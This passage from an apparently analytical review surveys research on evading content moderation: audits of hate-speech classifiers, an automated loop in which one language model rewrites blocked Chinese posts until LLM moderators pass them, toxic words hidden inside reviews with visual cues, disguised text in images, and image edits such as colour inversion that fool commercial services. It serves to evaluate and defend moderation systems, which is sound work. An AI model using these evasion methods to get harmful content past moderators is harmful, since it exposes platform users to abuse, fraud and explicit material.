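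The published English results show no clear progress in detecting hate. Markov and colleagues reported 0.797 for hateful content on a public test set, and OpenAI reports 0.790 for the 2024 model on what appears to be the same set. The score for harassment rose from 0.619 to 0.832. OpenAI revised its categories between the two tests, which may partly explain both results. Neither test separates implicit from explicit hate, so the 2024 model could have improved on one and worsened on the other.

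### Tests that isolate one ability

An overall score hides this kind of difference. Röttger and colleagues designed HateCheck to expose it using functional testing, a method from software engineering. Each test is a small set of sentences that checks one ability, such as recognising a threat or telling an insult from a quotation of it. HateCheck has 3,728 sentences in 29 tests, 18 with hateful sentences and 11 with harmless ones.

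The researchers built each harmless sentence by minimally changing a hateful one. "I love immigrants", for example, differs by one word from its hateful counterpart. A classifier that flags both is probably reacting to "immigrants", and one that passes both has missed the hostile verb. Five trained annotators checked every sentence, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed with the intended label.

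HateCheck, a set of tests for hate-speech classifiers, draws partly on interviews with 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag counter-speech, replies that object to hate. In tests in December 2020, Perspective flagged most counter-speech, whether or not the reply quoted the hate. It correctly passed only 18.4% of replies that referred to hate without quoting it. It recognised 85.0% of implicitly derogatory sentences, compared with nearly all openly hostile ones.

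Results on the harmless sentences mean little without results on the hateful ones. SiftNinja, another commercial service, correctly passed almost 80% of the counter-speech, but it was passing nearly everything and caught only 9.0% of the hateful sentences.

HateCheck contains only single messages in English, with nothing that depends on a conversation. It also excludes humour, because the people interviewed for its design disagreed about when a joke is hateful. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten other languages. It dropped the test for reclaimed slurs (insults that a group has adopted for itself) because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

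### An audit of five services

Hartmann and colleagues tested more services on much more varied text. Between March and August 2024, they sent over five million queries to Perspective and the moderation services of OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. All the text was in English, and the results for OpenAI predate its GPT-4o model.

They used four existing datasets, with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Civil Comments has long comments written by people, and the abuse in them is mostly explicit. HateXplain has short, explicit posts. SBIC has real posts that express stereotypes or other implicit hate, and ToxiGen has implicit hate written by a language model. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of hateful texts the service missed, and the second is the share of harmless texts it flagged.

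| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% / 7.5% | 20.0% / 44.2% | 25.1% / 12.9% | 51.9% / 7.2% |
| Google | 1.8% / 58.4% | 4.0% / 76.8% | 22.4% / 50.3% | 35.5% / 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% / 20.4% | 10.3% / 61.2% | 42.0% / 32.0% | 63.9% / 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% / 17.1% | 8.9% / 41.1% | 53.4% / 9.0% | 33.2% / 5.6% |
| Perspective | 20.9% / 3.3% | 20.6% / 42.3% | 55.0% / 21.8% | 75.4% / 1.2% |

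Every service missed a larger share of the implicit hate than of the explicit hate. Google's low miss rates are weak evidence of accuracy, because it also flagged most of the harmless texts in three of the datasets. It flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

The table's 33.2% miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably wrong. OpenAI's service had an accuracy of 70.3% and flagged 5.6% of the harmless texts. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, those figures imply a miss rate of about 54%. The ToxiGen figures for the other four services are consistent.

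Perspective's 75.4% also depends partly on the threshold used. Its AUC on ToxiGen was 0.829, so it separated hateful from harmless sentences fairly well, but most of the hateful ones scored below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but raised more false alarms. Google's AUC was only 0.650, so changing its threshold would not have helped much.

Few of these errors come from missing conversational context, because the datasets consist of standalone texts that people could generally label without seeing the rest of an exchange. In most of the misses, the services therefore failed to interpret the text itself. They would presumably miss more on a live forum, where some meanings depend on earlier messages.

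### Reliance on the names of groups

The audit also looked for causes. In one experiment, the researchers swapped the name of a minority for that of the corresponding majority in about 35,000 pairs of sentences and compared the scores:

difference = score with the majority's name − score with the minority's name

The average difference for "gay" was −0.24, which is the result if a sentence scores 0.10 with "straight" and 0.34 with "gay". The average across all LGBTQIA+ terms was −0.05. Differences for other minorities were also usually negative, though often small, and OpenAI's service showed the least bias.

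In another experiment, Hartmann and colleagues measured how much each word contributed to a mistaken verdict. Instead of deleting one word at a time, as TextBugger does, they used SHAP, which hides many combinations of words and averages each word's effect. Suppose a text scores 0.10 with both "fool" and "idiot" hidden, 0.80 with either one visible and 0.84 with both. Deleting "fool" lowers the score by only 0.04. SHAP averages that with the 0.70 that "fool" adds when "idiot" is hidden:

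contribution of "fool" = ½ × (0.80 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.84 − 0.80) = 0.37

Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" contributed heavily to false positives. Words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" pulled hateful ToxiGen sentences below the threshold. They had much the same effect as the harmless words that Gröndahl and colleagues added to abusive comments, but they were already part of the original sentences.

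Two of the researchers then read 1,086 missed texts and 928 wrongly flagged ones from HateXplain and ToxiGen and assigned each a likely cause. The table shows some of the causes as shares of each service's errors.

| Cause | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Missed:* implicit hate | 23% | 19% | 24% | 28% | 24% |
| *Missed:* unfamiliar name for a group | 15% | 12% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
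| *Missed:* altered spelling | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| *Flagged:* neutral mention of a group | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
| *Flagged:* counter-speech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| *Flagged:* reclaimed word | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

These figures are shares of errors, not error rates. For example, counter-speech made up 9% of the texts Amazon wrongly flagged, but the audit does not report how much counter-speech Amazon handled correctly. HateCheck reports error rates, but for older models.

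Altered spelling accounts for very few of the misses, probably because few of the texts contained any. Most of the people who wrote them had not been trying to get past a filter, so the low figure is weak evidence of how the services would handle deliberate misspelling. The services still missed plenty of hate written without altered spelling.

Assigning the causes took some judgement. When the two researchers worked independently, their agreement was about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

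### When it is only a disagreement about policy

A provider could argue, with some justification, that these cases are not evasion because its classifier enforces a narrower policy than the researchers have in mind. The two readers thought that 7% to 12% of each service's supposed misses were not hateful. They were unsure about another 12% to 18%, either about the label or about why the service had gone wrong. Definitions also affected the results when Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's model with Perspective. OpenAI's model did better on data labelled under OpenAI's rules, while Perspective did better on four of the five categories in Jigsaw's data.

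The reply is strongest for reclaimed slurs and jokes. A site for a general audience may reasonably ban a slur no matter who uses it, and a classifier that flags every use would then be working as intended.

A moderation service can also break its provider's own rules. Under the rules that Markov and colleagues gave OpenAI's labellers, it was an error to pass a derogatory stereotype or to flag someone who quoted hate in order to criticise it. AWS's definition of hate speech includes criticising or insulting a group because of its identity, which a person can do without a slur. However, the audit applied the researchers' own definition, so it didn't measure how many of the errors also broke the provider's rules.

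A moderator could use a pair of sentences to test whether a coded term is why a classifier missed something. If the classifier passes "Time to get the tourists out of the park" but flags the same sentence with "immigrants" in place of "tourists", the policy evidently covers the content and the code word hid it. If it passes both, the cause may be a narrow policy or an ordinary error. A third sentence, such as "Time to invite the immigrants to the park", would check that the classifier isn't reacting only to the word "immigrants".

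Hartmann and colleagues had no such pairs, so their miss rates are not attack success rates. Coded terms also complicate the requirement that people still recognise the harm. Regular readers of the forum would recognise it, but a hired moderator might miss it, as the classifier did. The requirement must therefore be that the intended readers or the targets recognise it.

### Supplying the missing context

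The obvious remedy is to send the classifier more than one message. Hartmann and colleagues suggest including the sender, the recipient, the group under discussion and the forum's topic, and cite earlier studies in which such information improved detection. A site could already add the preceding messages to the text it submits, but the service would then score the whole exchange, and the site could not tell from that score whether the abuse came from the newest message or an earlier one.

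At the time of the audit, OpenAI recommended splitting long texts into pieces of under 2,000 characters for better accuracy, which can separate a passage from its context. If an essay quotes an insult at the end of one piece and condemns it at the start of the next, the classifier receives the insult without the condemnation. OpenAI did not explain what to do when the classifier flagged one piece but not another.

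Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, built a classifier that judges a reply together with the last few turns of the conversation. They show the exchange to a general-purpose language model, ask whether it is safe to continue and treat "no" as a sign of toxicity. They report that their classifiers outperformed OpenAI's and Perspective's by 28.4% in the best case. They designed the method to clean chatbot training data, not to moderate forums. Recent turns would help with the remark about Dana and the quoted neighbour, but they would reveal the meaning of "tourists" only if somebody had recently made it clear.

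## Evading large language models used as moderators

A site can also use an LLM moderator, a large language model instructed or fine-tuned to decide whether content breaks a policy. These models have learned from a great deal of text, including slang, puns, typos and metaphors, and a site can explain its policy to them in ordinary sentences, so they should be harder to evade than a classifier that relies heavily on particular words.

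The best large language models are hard to evade with older attacks. Yang and colleagues ran TextBugger, an automated attack from 2018, against thirteen moderation systems. It got 32.5% of short toxic sentences past Perspective and 62.3% past the smallest ShieldGemma model, but only 7.6% past GPT-4o and 5.2% past Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-4o missed up to 11% of unaltered sentences, depending on the category, so TextBugger may account for very little of the 7.6%.

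An attacker can use a large language model as well, though.

### Rewriting after each verdict

In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) automated the way a persistent poster rephrases a blocked post and tries again. The researchers, who work at Alibaba, started with 5,002 Chinese posts that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The posts include abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising that tries to lure people to contacts outside the platform. Professional moderators noted what each post meant and how its writer had disguised the meaning.

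The researchers then sorted the posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts with similar meanings and disguises. The attack uses a single set of written instructions to rewrite every post in a cluster, so a high score means that the method is reusable. Hosseini and colleagues raised a similar possibility in 2017 with their dictionary of misspellings.

Each round has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the posts according to the current instructions.
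2. The moderator under test passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a short reason.
3. The attacker's model compares each rewrite with the original post and rates from 1 to 5 how well the harmful meaning has survived.
4. The attacker's model reads the verdicts, reasons and ratings, works out whether the rewrites were too obvious or too obscure, and drafts new instructions.

The program keeps the new instructions only if they score higher than the old ones, and it stops after twelve rounds. One model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, does all the attacker's work. The score is:

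score = average over the cluster of (passed × readability)

Here "passed" is 1 or 0, and readability is (rating − 1) ÷ 4, which turns the ratings into numbers from 0 to 1. For the published results, a rewrite counts as a success if it passes and has a readability of at least 0.5, which means a rating of 3 or more. An invented cluster of four posts might look like this:

| Post | Verdict | Rating | Readability | Passed × readability | Success? |
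|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | passed | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| 2 | passed | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |
| 3 | passed | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | no |
| 4 | blocked | 5 | 1.00 | 0 | no |

The score is 1.75 ÷ 4, or 0.44, and the success rate is 50%. Because the two numbers are multiplied, a text must meet both conditions of evasion to score above zero. Pleasant nonsense that always passes scores zero, as does a perfectly clear insult that the moderator blocks.

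### Seven leading models

Jian and colleagues tested seven leading general-purpose models as moderators. They also submitted the original posts without any rewriting, using the same moderation instructions.

| Moderator | Original posts missed | Success rate after twelve rounds | Success rate for abusive posts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
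| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

The first column shows that LLM moderators caught about 62% of posts that had already slipped past the platforms' own moderation, although the instructions told them which kind of violation to look for. The second column shows that this advantage doesn't last against an attacker who keeps trying. The attacker's success rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, so an attacker would not need all twelve rounds.

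The 80.3% is a share of all posts, including the 38.4% that the models missed before the attack. Posts that the models originally caught but missed after the attack therefore make up at least 41.9% of the total. Since the models originally caught 61.6% of posts, the attack success rate, as defined for the earlier cases, is at least 41.9 ÷ 61.6, or 68%.

Abuse was the hardest category to disguise. Success rates averaged 91.7% for pornography and 89.8% for gambling and fraud. This may be because a gambling advertisement can work as a hint to people who already want to gamble, whereas an insult loses most of its force if the target has to decode it.

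### How much depended on the attacker

Jian and colleagues chose DeepSeek's model as the attacker because it is less cautious than the leading models about such requests. They repeated the test against Gemini 3.1 Pro with two other attackers. Qwen3-32B succeeded 39.9% of the time, compared with 73.0% for DeepSeek's model. Gemini had missed 37.1% of the posts before any rewriting, so rewriting them with Qwen3-32B added less than 3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 succeeded only 12.3% of the time, mainly because it refused, wrote something harmless or returned a warning for 79.5% of the requests.

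The 73% figure therefore applies to one pairing of attacker and moderator. The lower figures offer little reassurance, however, because a real attacker can also pick the least cautious model that does the job well.

Unlike ordinary posters, the simulated attacker receives the moderator's reason for every verdict. It also gets about 60,000 verdicts from each moderator, over twelve rounds with 5,002 posts. A platform would probably notice someone submitting thousands of variations of the same advertisement.

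An attacker could practise on one model and then post to a site that uses another. To test whether this works, the researchers took 1,000 finished rewrites made against each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and submitted them to the other two. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the success rate against the original model.

GPT-5.5 missed 31.7% of the original posts, 48.7% of the rewrites made against Claude and 52.8% of those made against Gemini. Across all six combinations, rewrites made against one model raised another model's miss rate by roughly 14 to 21 points. That is a worthwhile gain for an attacker and requires no further queries, but it is much smaller than the 36 to 41 points gained by adapting to each of the three models.

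### Whether people could still understand the posts

The model that rated readability was given the original post, so it had an easier task than a stranger who reads only the rewrite. For advertising posts, a rating of 3 is enough to count as a success, even though the rating guide defines a 3 as contact details that are mostly complete but take considerable reasoning to recover.

Jian and colleagues therefore had people check 438 rewrites that had passed. They recognised the harmful intent in 83.8% of those the model had rated readable and 77.1% of those it had rated unreadable. The model's ratings were evidently a poor guide to whether people could understand a rewrite. Because the model rejected many rewrites that people understood, the researchers call their success rates a conservative lower bound.

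That conclusion is doubtful for the seven leading models. If people recognise the harm in only 83.8% of the counted successes, the success rate falls from 80.3% to 67.3%. The other 19.7% of rewrites were not counted as successes, some because the moderator blocked them. For the true rate to return to 80.3%, about 17 of those 19.7 points would have to be rewrites that passed the moderator but got a low rating. The true rate is more likely to be between 67% and 80%, though the human check covered all thirteen moderators in the study and its results may not apply exactly to these seven.

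The moderators' instructions also helped the attacker. Each model had to pass a post if the evidence was insufficient, so as not to annoy ordinary users. Jian and colleagues point out that the same instructions applied to the original posts, so leniency alone can't explain the increase. Still, an instruction to pass doubtful posts is particularly useful to an attacker who rewrites posts to make violations less clear. Stricter instructions would presumably catch more rewrites but also flag more harmless posts. The benchmark can't measure how many more, because it contains no harmless posts.

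The choice of posts also limits the results. All of them had already got past a platform's moderation once, so even the 38.4% figure is a poor measure of how often these models miss ordinary abuse. The posts are also all in Chinese, which offers many ways to disguise a word because many characters sound alike or can be split into parts. An English version might produce lower rates. The seven models are general assistants working from a short prompt, so the results don't directly apply to dedicated services such as OpenAI's moderation API.

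### Safety fine-tuning

A platform could also train a smaller model to moderate content. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 5,000 real posts from a moderation platform, half of which experts had labelled harmful and half harmless. The posts covered the same five kinds of violation. The researchers then ran the attack from scratch against each model.

| Small model | Success rate before fine-tuning | Success rate after |
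|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

One model improved slightly, one hardly changed and one got slightly worse. The gain was larger for pornographic posts against Qwen3-4B, whose success rate fell from 98.6% to 79.0%, but the success rates for spam and advertising against the same model rose by 2 to 3 points.

The 5,000 posts did not include rewrites from the attack, so this tests ordinary moderation data rather than adversarial training. Much simpler classifiers trained on ordinary comments had shown the same weakness. The study doesn't show whether training on the rewrites would have worked better, or whether new attacks would have undone the gain.

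### What readers notice on the page

EvoHarmBench changes the wording, and the reader has to work out the meaning. Yang and colleagues left the harmful words readable and exploited how people look at a page.

If someone underlines six words in a newspaper column, a reader can pick them out and read them as a message. A text classifier receives the whole column as one sequence of tokens, with those six words scattered among the rest, and may not receive the underlining at all.

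The researchers placed toxic sentences of up to ten words inside glowing reviews of hotels, restaurants, films and products, and used visual cues to make the toxic words stand out. They based the cues on formatting that ordinary users can apply on sites such as Reddit and YouTube.

The human evaluation is far more thorough than those in most evasion studies. In the first round, 120 people compared 108 combinations of cues and chose those that made the harm easiest to recognise. In the second, 250 people examined texts made with the best 21 combinations and typed any harmful words they found. After the researchers checked the answers, recognition averaged 80% and ranged from 72% to 92%.

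The participants knew they were looking for harmful content, so people scrolling through real reviews would probably notice less of it. But other participants who received the same warning and only harmless texts wrongly reported harm about 3% of the time, so the warning didn't simply make people answer "yes" to everything.

The next table covers seven of the ten systems that faced the most recognisable version. The attacker had one attempt per sentence.

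| System | Hateful sentences detected: plain | Hateful sentences detected: inside a review | Insults detected: plain | Insults detected: inside a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 95.6% | 2.9% | 77.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 4.4% | 89.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 11.8% | 92.0% | 10.1% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 86.8% | 11.8% | 60.9% | 11.6% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 94.1% | 1.5% | 78.3% | 3.6% |
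| Perspective | 77.9% | 1.5% | 61.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 91.2% | 0% | 74.6% | 0% |

Nearly every sentence got past moderation within three attempts. These results cover English text and include the dedicated moderation services that EvoHarmBench left out.

The larger models' better grasp of language did not protect them against this attack. Yang and colleagues also tested four small classifiers built on BERT and similar models. These caught only 60% to 69% of the plain sentences, well below GPT-4o, but they caught 15% to 20% of the sentences inside reviews, which GPT-4o mostly missed. GPT-4o is very good at interpreting sentences, but the toxic sentence no longer appears as a sentence in the token sequence.

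The attack also owes much of its success to mixing the toxic words into a review, which works in much the same way as the words Gröndahl and colleagues added in their earlier attack. Mixing alone, without any visual cues, got about 70% of the texts past Perspective. The best visual cues raised the figure to 99%.

A text API receives characters, not their appearance, so it isn't obvious why purely visual formatting should change the score. The researchers don't explain how they passed the formatting to each service. A platform that sends plain text might therefore see a smaller effect than the reported 99%, although even 70% would be a serious problem.

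Yang and colleagues considered several defences. Changing the thresholds for Perspective and Azure helped little, and settings that stopped more of the attack sharply reduced accuracy on an even mix of harmful and harmless sentences. A platform could strip the formatting before classification, but cues that change the characters themselves would survive, and people still recognised the harm in about 80% of cases with one of these cues. They also say that warning an LLM moderator about the trick through its prompt generalised poorly, while fine-tuning small classifiers on altered examples could help. They publish no detection rates for either approach, so both claims are hard to assess.

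### Showing the moderator a picture

A more natural solution might be to show the moderator the text as it appears to the reader. Boucher and colleagues' character recognition defence used the same principle. Multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, could read and judge the displayed text in one step.

However, they would need to read about as well as people do. For *Making MLLMs Blind* (2026), Li, Ma and colleagues, who are not the team behind TextBugger, assembled 1,700 images containing harmful text that people can read. Three people checked each image, and the team kept it only if at least two agreed on its content.

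In 1,400 of the images, the lettering is hard for a model to pick out from its surroundings. In the other 300, the words are easier to read but appear in a setting that makes them look innocent. Each model had to write down any text in the image and then label the image safe or unsafe, so failures to read the words can be distinguished from failures to understand them.

| Model | Hard to read: images passed | Hard to read: text extracted | Misleading setting: images passed | Misleading setting: text extracted |
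|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 9.9% | 98.7% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9% | 22.6% | 83.7% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 93.1% | 15.5% | 89.7% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 90.4% | 16.8% | 90.3% | 59.9% |

In the first group, the models mostly passed the images because they hadn't found the text in them. In the second group, three of the four models extracted the text more than half the time but still passed more than 80% of the images. Size made little difference among the Qwen models.

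The measure of extraction is lenient because it counts any answer that contains every character of the hidden text, in any order. A model that wrote "post" would get credit for "stop", and this could easily happen in images crowded with other text. In some cases where a model seemed not to understand the words, it had probably failed to read them.

There is also no control test with the same words in plain lettering, so the percentages are miss rates, not attack success rates. GPT-5 rated 99% of one type of image safe, even though it apparently extracted the text from 58% of them. It may have misunderstood the words, or it may have used a narrower definition of "unsafe" and would have rated the same words safe in plain lettering too.

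Li and colleagues tested more models on a tenth of the images. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall miss rate, at 82.4%. The "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, which reason at length before answering, missed more than the ordinary versions at all four sizes, by 3 to 8 percentage points. Newer models may read these images better.

The team then tested two defences. The first was a detailed prompt that told the largest Qwen model to inspect the image for odd textures, transcribe all the text and look for hidden meanings. This cut the miss rate from 90.4% to 83.2% but raised the false positive rate from 1.5% to 4.2%. The prompt had no effect on images that hide words in the shapes of a scene, 99% of which still passed, because the model couldn't reason about words it hadn't read.

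The second defence was to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on half the images and an equal number of harmless ones, then test it on the other half. The miss rate dropped from 95.0% to 13.5%, a far bigger improvement than any in EvoHarmBench. But the training and test images used the same nine kinds of disguise, whereas the EvoHarmBench attacker could adapt to each fine-tuned model.

The model had not become much better at reading the hidden text, either, extracting it from 34.9% of the images, up from 24.8%. Li and colleagues infer that it had mostly learned what disguised images look like. That is still useful to a moderator who only needs to know which images to hold back, if few harmless ones look similar.

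The false positive rate rose from 1.6% to 8.2%. If people uploaded 100,000 images and 1,000 of them contained disguised harmful text, the fine-tuned model would catch about 865 of those and wrongly flag about 8,100 of the rest, so roughly nine out of ten flags would be mistakes. The harmless images in the test came from the web at large. A stricter test would use harmless images in the same styles as the harmful ones, such as handwritten menus and hand-lettered posters. A model that has learned to associate those styles with harmful text would probably flag many more of them.

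## Simple image edits against commercial image moderation services

Most pictures that break a platform's rules do so by showing nudity, violence or self-harm, not through hidden text. A site can send them to a hosted image service from Google, Amazon or OpenAI, as it does comments to a text service. Anyone with ordinary photo software can turn such a picture grey, invert its colours or cover it with speckles, and each of these edits changes some verdicts from unsafe to safe.

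### Cloud detectors in 2019

Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, tested the image services of AWS, Azure, Google, Baidu and Alibaba. (The lead author is not the Li of TextBugger or of *Making MLLMs Blind*.) They picked 100 pornographic images and, for each service, kept the ones it labelled correctly before any edits. That left 95 images for Baidu but only 54 for Azure.

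The researchers tried five ordinary edits: random "Gaussian" noise, greyscale, reduction to pure black and white, extra brightness, and "salt and pepper" noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. They report a success rate of about 100%, but this means little because they kept increasing the brightness or the salt and pepper noise until the verdict changed. The results for the two edits below are more informative because the researchers did not keep increasing their strength.

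| Edit | Azure | Google | AWS | Alibaba | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 56% | 54% | 46% | 3% | 2% |
| Greyscale | 22% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

With so few images, small differences could be due to chance, but the gap between the two Chinese services and the others on Gaussian noise is too large to be explained that way. Li and colleagues suggest that Baidu and Alibaba put more work into detecting pornography because Chinese censorship is stricter. The results for violent images fit this explanation, as Baidu's service let through 84% of them when they were converted to greyscale.

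The researchers also smoothed the images with noise filters before submitting them. One filter cut the success rate of salt and pepper noise against AWS from 100% to 8%. Against Alibaba, the same filter raised the success rate of Gaussian noise from 3% to 42%, presumably because it blurred details the detector needed.

AWS (2024) later announced a new image moderation model with 26 additional labels and better accuracy, so the 2019 percentages don't describe the model its customers use now.

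### Altered adverts on Chinese platforms

People were already using such edits to make money. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) searched about four million images for pornographic adverts altered to get past moderation. The images, collected in 2018, came from the forum site Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo, which both ban explicit content.

Adverts need contact details, so their search program first looked for text or a QR code. Adverts must also keep some of the explicit content fairly clear to attract customers, so the program located each person in the picture and examined that part separately, which kept noise elsewhere from interfering. Finally, it ran the image through four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and counted the advert only if at least one of them missed it.

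The program found 4,353 adverts. Noise was the most common edit, at 48.9%, followed by stickers or other objects over sensitive areas (34.8%), rotation (24.9%), blurring (19.0%) and altered colours (3.7%). Many adverts combined several edits. These percentages partly reflect one group's habits, because a single campaign accounted for 1,238 variants of the same picture, more than a quarter of the total.

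Some of the 4,353 reported adverts may be false alarms. In a test on 500 images, half of which were altered adverts, 91% of the program's flags were correct. But only about one image in a thousand on the two platforms was such an advert, so even a low rate of false alarms could have produced a large share of the results. Yuan and colleagues call the adverts confirmed and sorted them by type of edit, so they presumably looked at them, but they don't report how many errors they removed.

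Yahoo's detector caught 39.7% of the adverts, Baidu's 35.5%, Google's 30.1% (the paper prints 30.9%, which doesn't match its count) and Clarifai's 28.5%. Of the adverts, 35.6% got past all four. The researchers didn't include altered adverts that every detector caught, which lowered the detection rates.

The researchers found no adverts made with gradient-based attacks, which use a model's weights to calculate nearly invisible changes to an image. Their program caught 196 of the 200 such images they made themselves, so it would probably have caught any adverts that used these attacks. Advertisers have little reason to use them, because viewers don't mind visible edits.

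The practice may have been mostly a response to strict moderation in China. A smaller search of 80,000 images on Twitter found only six such adverts.

### Three services in 2026

*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci et al.) tested whether newer services built on large general-purpose models had become more robust to simple edits. The team sent about 600,000 queries to OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google SafeSearch.

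The study used seven edits that require no knowledge of the moderation service. Three have a fixed effect: greyscale, colour inversion (as in a photographic negative), and swapping the red, green and blue channels. The other four have adjustable strength: two kinds of blur, Gaussian noise, and salt and pepper noise.

To compare the services, the researchers drew 1,000 images at random from LSPD, a large dataset for detecting pornography. OpenAI's service flagged 912 of them as unsafe, Amazon's 962 and Google's 985. The researchers measured the attack's success rate against each service only on the images that service had flagged. Otherwise, an edit that changed nothing would have had an 8.8% success rate against OpenAI's service, which had passed 88 of the unedited images.

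They then tested OpenAI's service on two more datasets. It judged unsafe 704 of the 3,010 images they took from UnsafeBench's sexual content, violence and self-harm categories, and 1,337 of the 11,605 captioned pictures in Hateful Memes. The table gives the attack success rates for the three fixed edits.

| Edit | Amazon, pornography | Google, pornography | OpenAI, pornography | OpenAI, UnsafeBench | OpenAI, Hateful Memes |
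|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |
| Colour inversion | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |
| Channel swapping | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |

Inversion changed 423 of Amazon's 962 unsafe verdicts to safe, along with 74 of OpenAI's and 62 of Google's. If the images each service originally missed still passed after inversion, 461 of the 1,000 inverted images would get past Amazon, 162 past OpenAI and 77 past Google. A site owner may care more about these totals than about the success rates.

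It isn't clear why inversion worked so well against Amazon. Dependence on skin colour can't be the whole explanation, because greyscale also removes skin colour and changed fewer than 2% of the verdicts. Unlike the other two edits, inversion swaps light and dark, which reverses the shading on a body. A model trained on many black-and-white photographs but few negatives might behave this way, though Amazon has not disclosed enough for outsiders to check.

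Alecci and colleagues conclude that switching to a service built on a large general-purpose model does not by itself reliably prevent evasion. The results for OpenAI's service support this, but they don't show whether such services are harder or easier to evade than older ones, because the study included no classifier known to be an older type.

### Limiting the damage to an image

The researchers required each edited image to keep a minimum similarity to the original, so that blur and noise could not destroy the picture. For each image, they submitted the strongest version of the edit that stayed above that minimum.

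They measured similarity with MS-SSIM, which Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik, in *Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*, introduced in 2003. It compares small patches of the two images in three ways. Leaving out some small constants that prevent division by zero, the formulas are:

luminance = 2 × mean₁ × mean₂ ÷ (mean₁² + mean₂²)

contrast = 2 × spread₁ × spread₂ ÷ (spread₁² + spread₂²)

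structure = covariance ÷ (spread₁ × spread₂)

The mean is the patch's average brightness, and the spread is the standard deviation of its brightness. Covariance is positive if the light and dark areas are in the same places in both patches and negative if they have changed places. The product of the three results is the similarity. Here is an invented patch of three pixels:

| Version | Brightness | Luminance | Contrast | Structure | Similarity |
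|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50, 100, 150 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly brighter | 70, 120, 170 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Two pixels exchanged | 50, 150, 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Negative | 205, 155, 105 | 0.91 | 1 | −1 | −0.91 |

The "multi-scale" part repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the image, each half the width and height of the one before, but compares luminance only at the smallest size. It then raises the result for each size to a power and multiplies these together. The powers add up to 1, and they are 0.045 for the full-size image and 0.300 for the third of the five sizes. Damage to fine detail therefore lowers the overall score only slightly. If the full-size comparison gives 0.2 and the other four give 0.9, the overall score is 0.84. If the third comparison gives 0.2 instead, the score is 0.57.

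With a floor of 0.6, salt-and-pepper noise changed 45.53% of Amazon's unsafe verdicts on pornography, 31.68% of Google's and 30.37% of OpenAI's. Lower floors allowed stronger edits, which changed more verdicts. The researchers submitted only one version of each image at each floor, so an attacker who tried several strengths might do better.

An MS-SSIM floor of 0.6 does not guarantee that people can still tell what the picture shows. Wang and colleagues designed MS-SSIM to predict how good an image looks. They set the exponents in its formula using the judgements of eight people, one of whom was an author, and tested it on 344 images that differed from their originals only through compression. Scores in that test ran from about 0.7 to 1, so 0.6 is below the range they checked.

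The measure can give a very low score to an image that people still recognize. The negative in the table is an example, since a person can usually make out the subject of a photographic negative. Alecci and colleagues set no minimum score for the three fixed edits, so this problem didn't affect their figures for inversion.

They describe the content of the edited images as still recognisable but report no test with human viewers. The claim is easy to accept for greyscale and plausible for inversion, but it needs checking for heavy noise. How much of the content must stay recognisable also depends on the sender's purpose. In the 2019 tests, reducing a politician's portrait to pure black and white left the face easy to recognise, while the same edit made pornographic images much harder to see. An inverted image might serve someone who wants to harass or shock, but an advertiser needs the picture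 to stay attractive, which may be why so few of the adverts on Tieba and Weibo had altered colours.

### Which content was easiest to disguise

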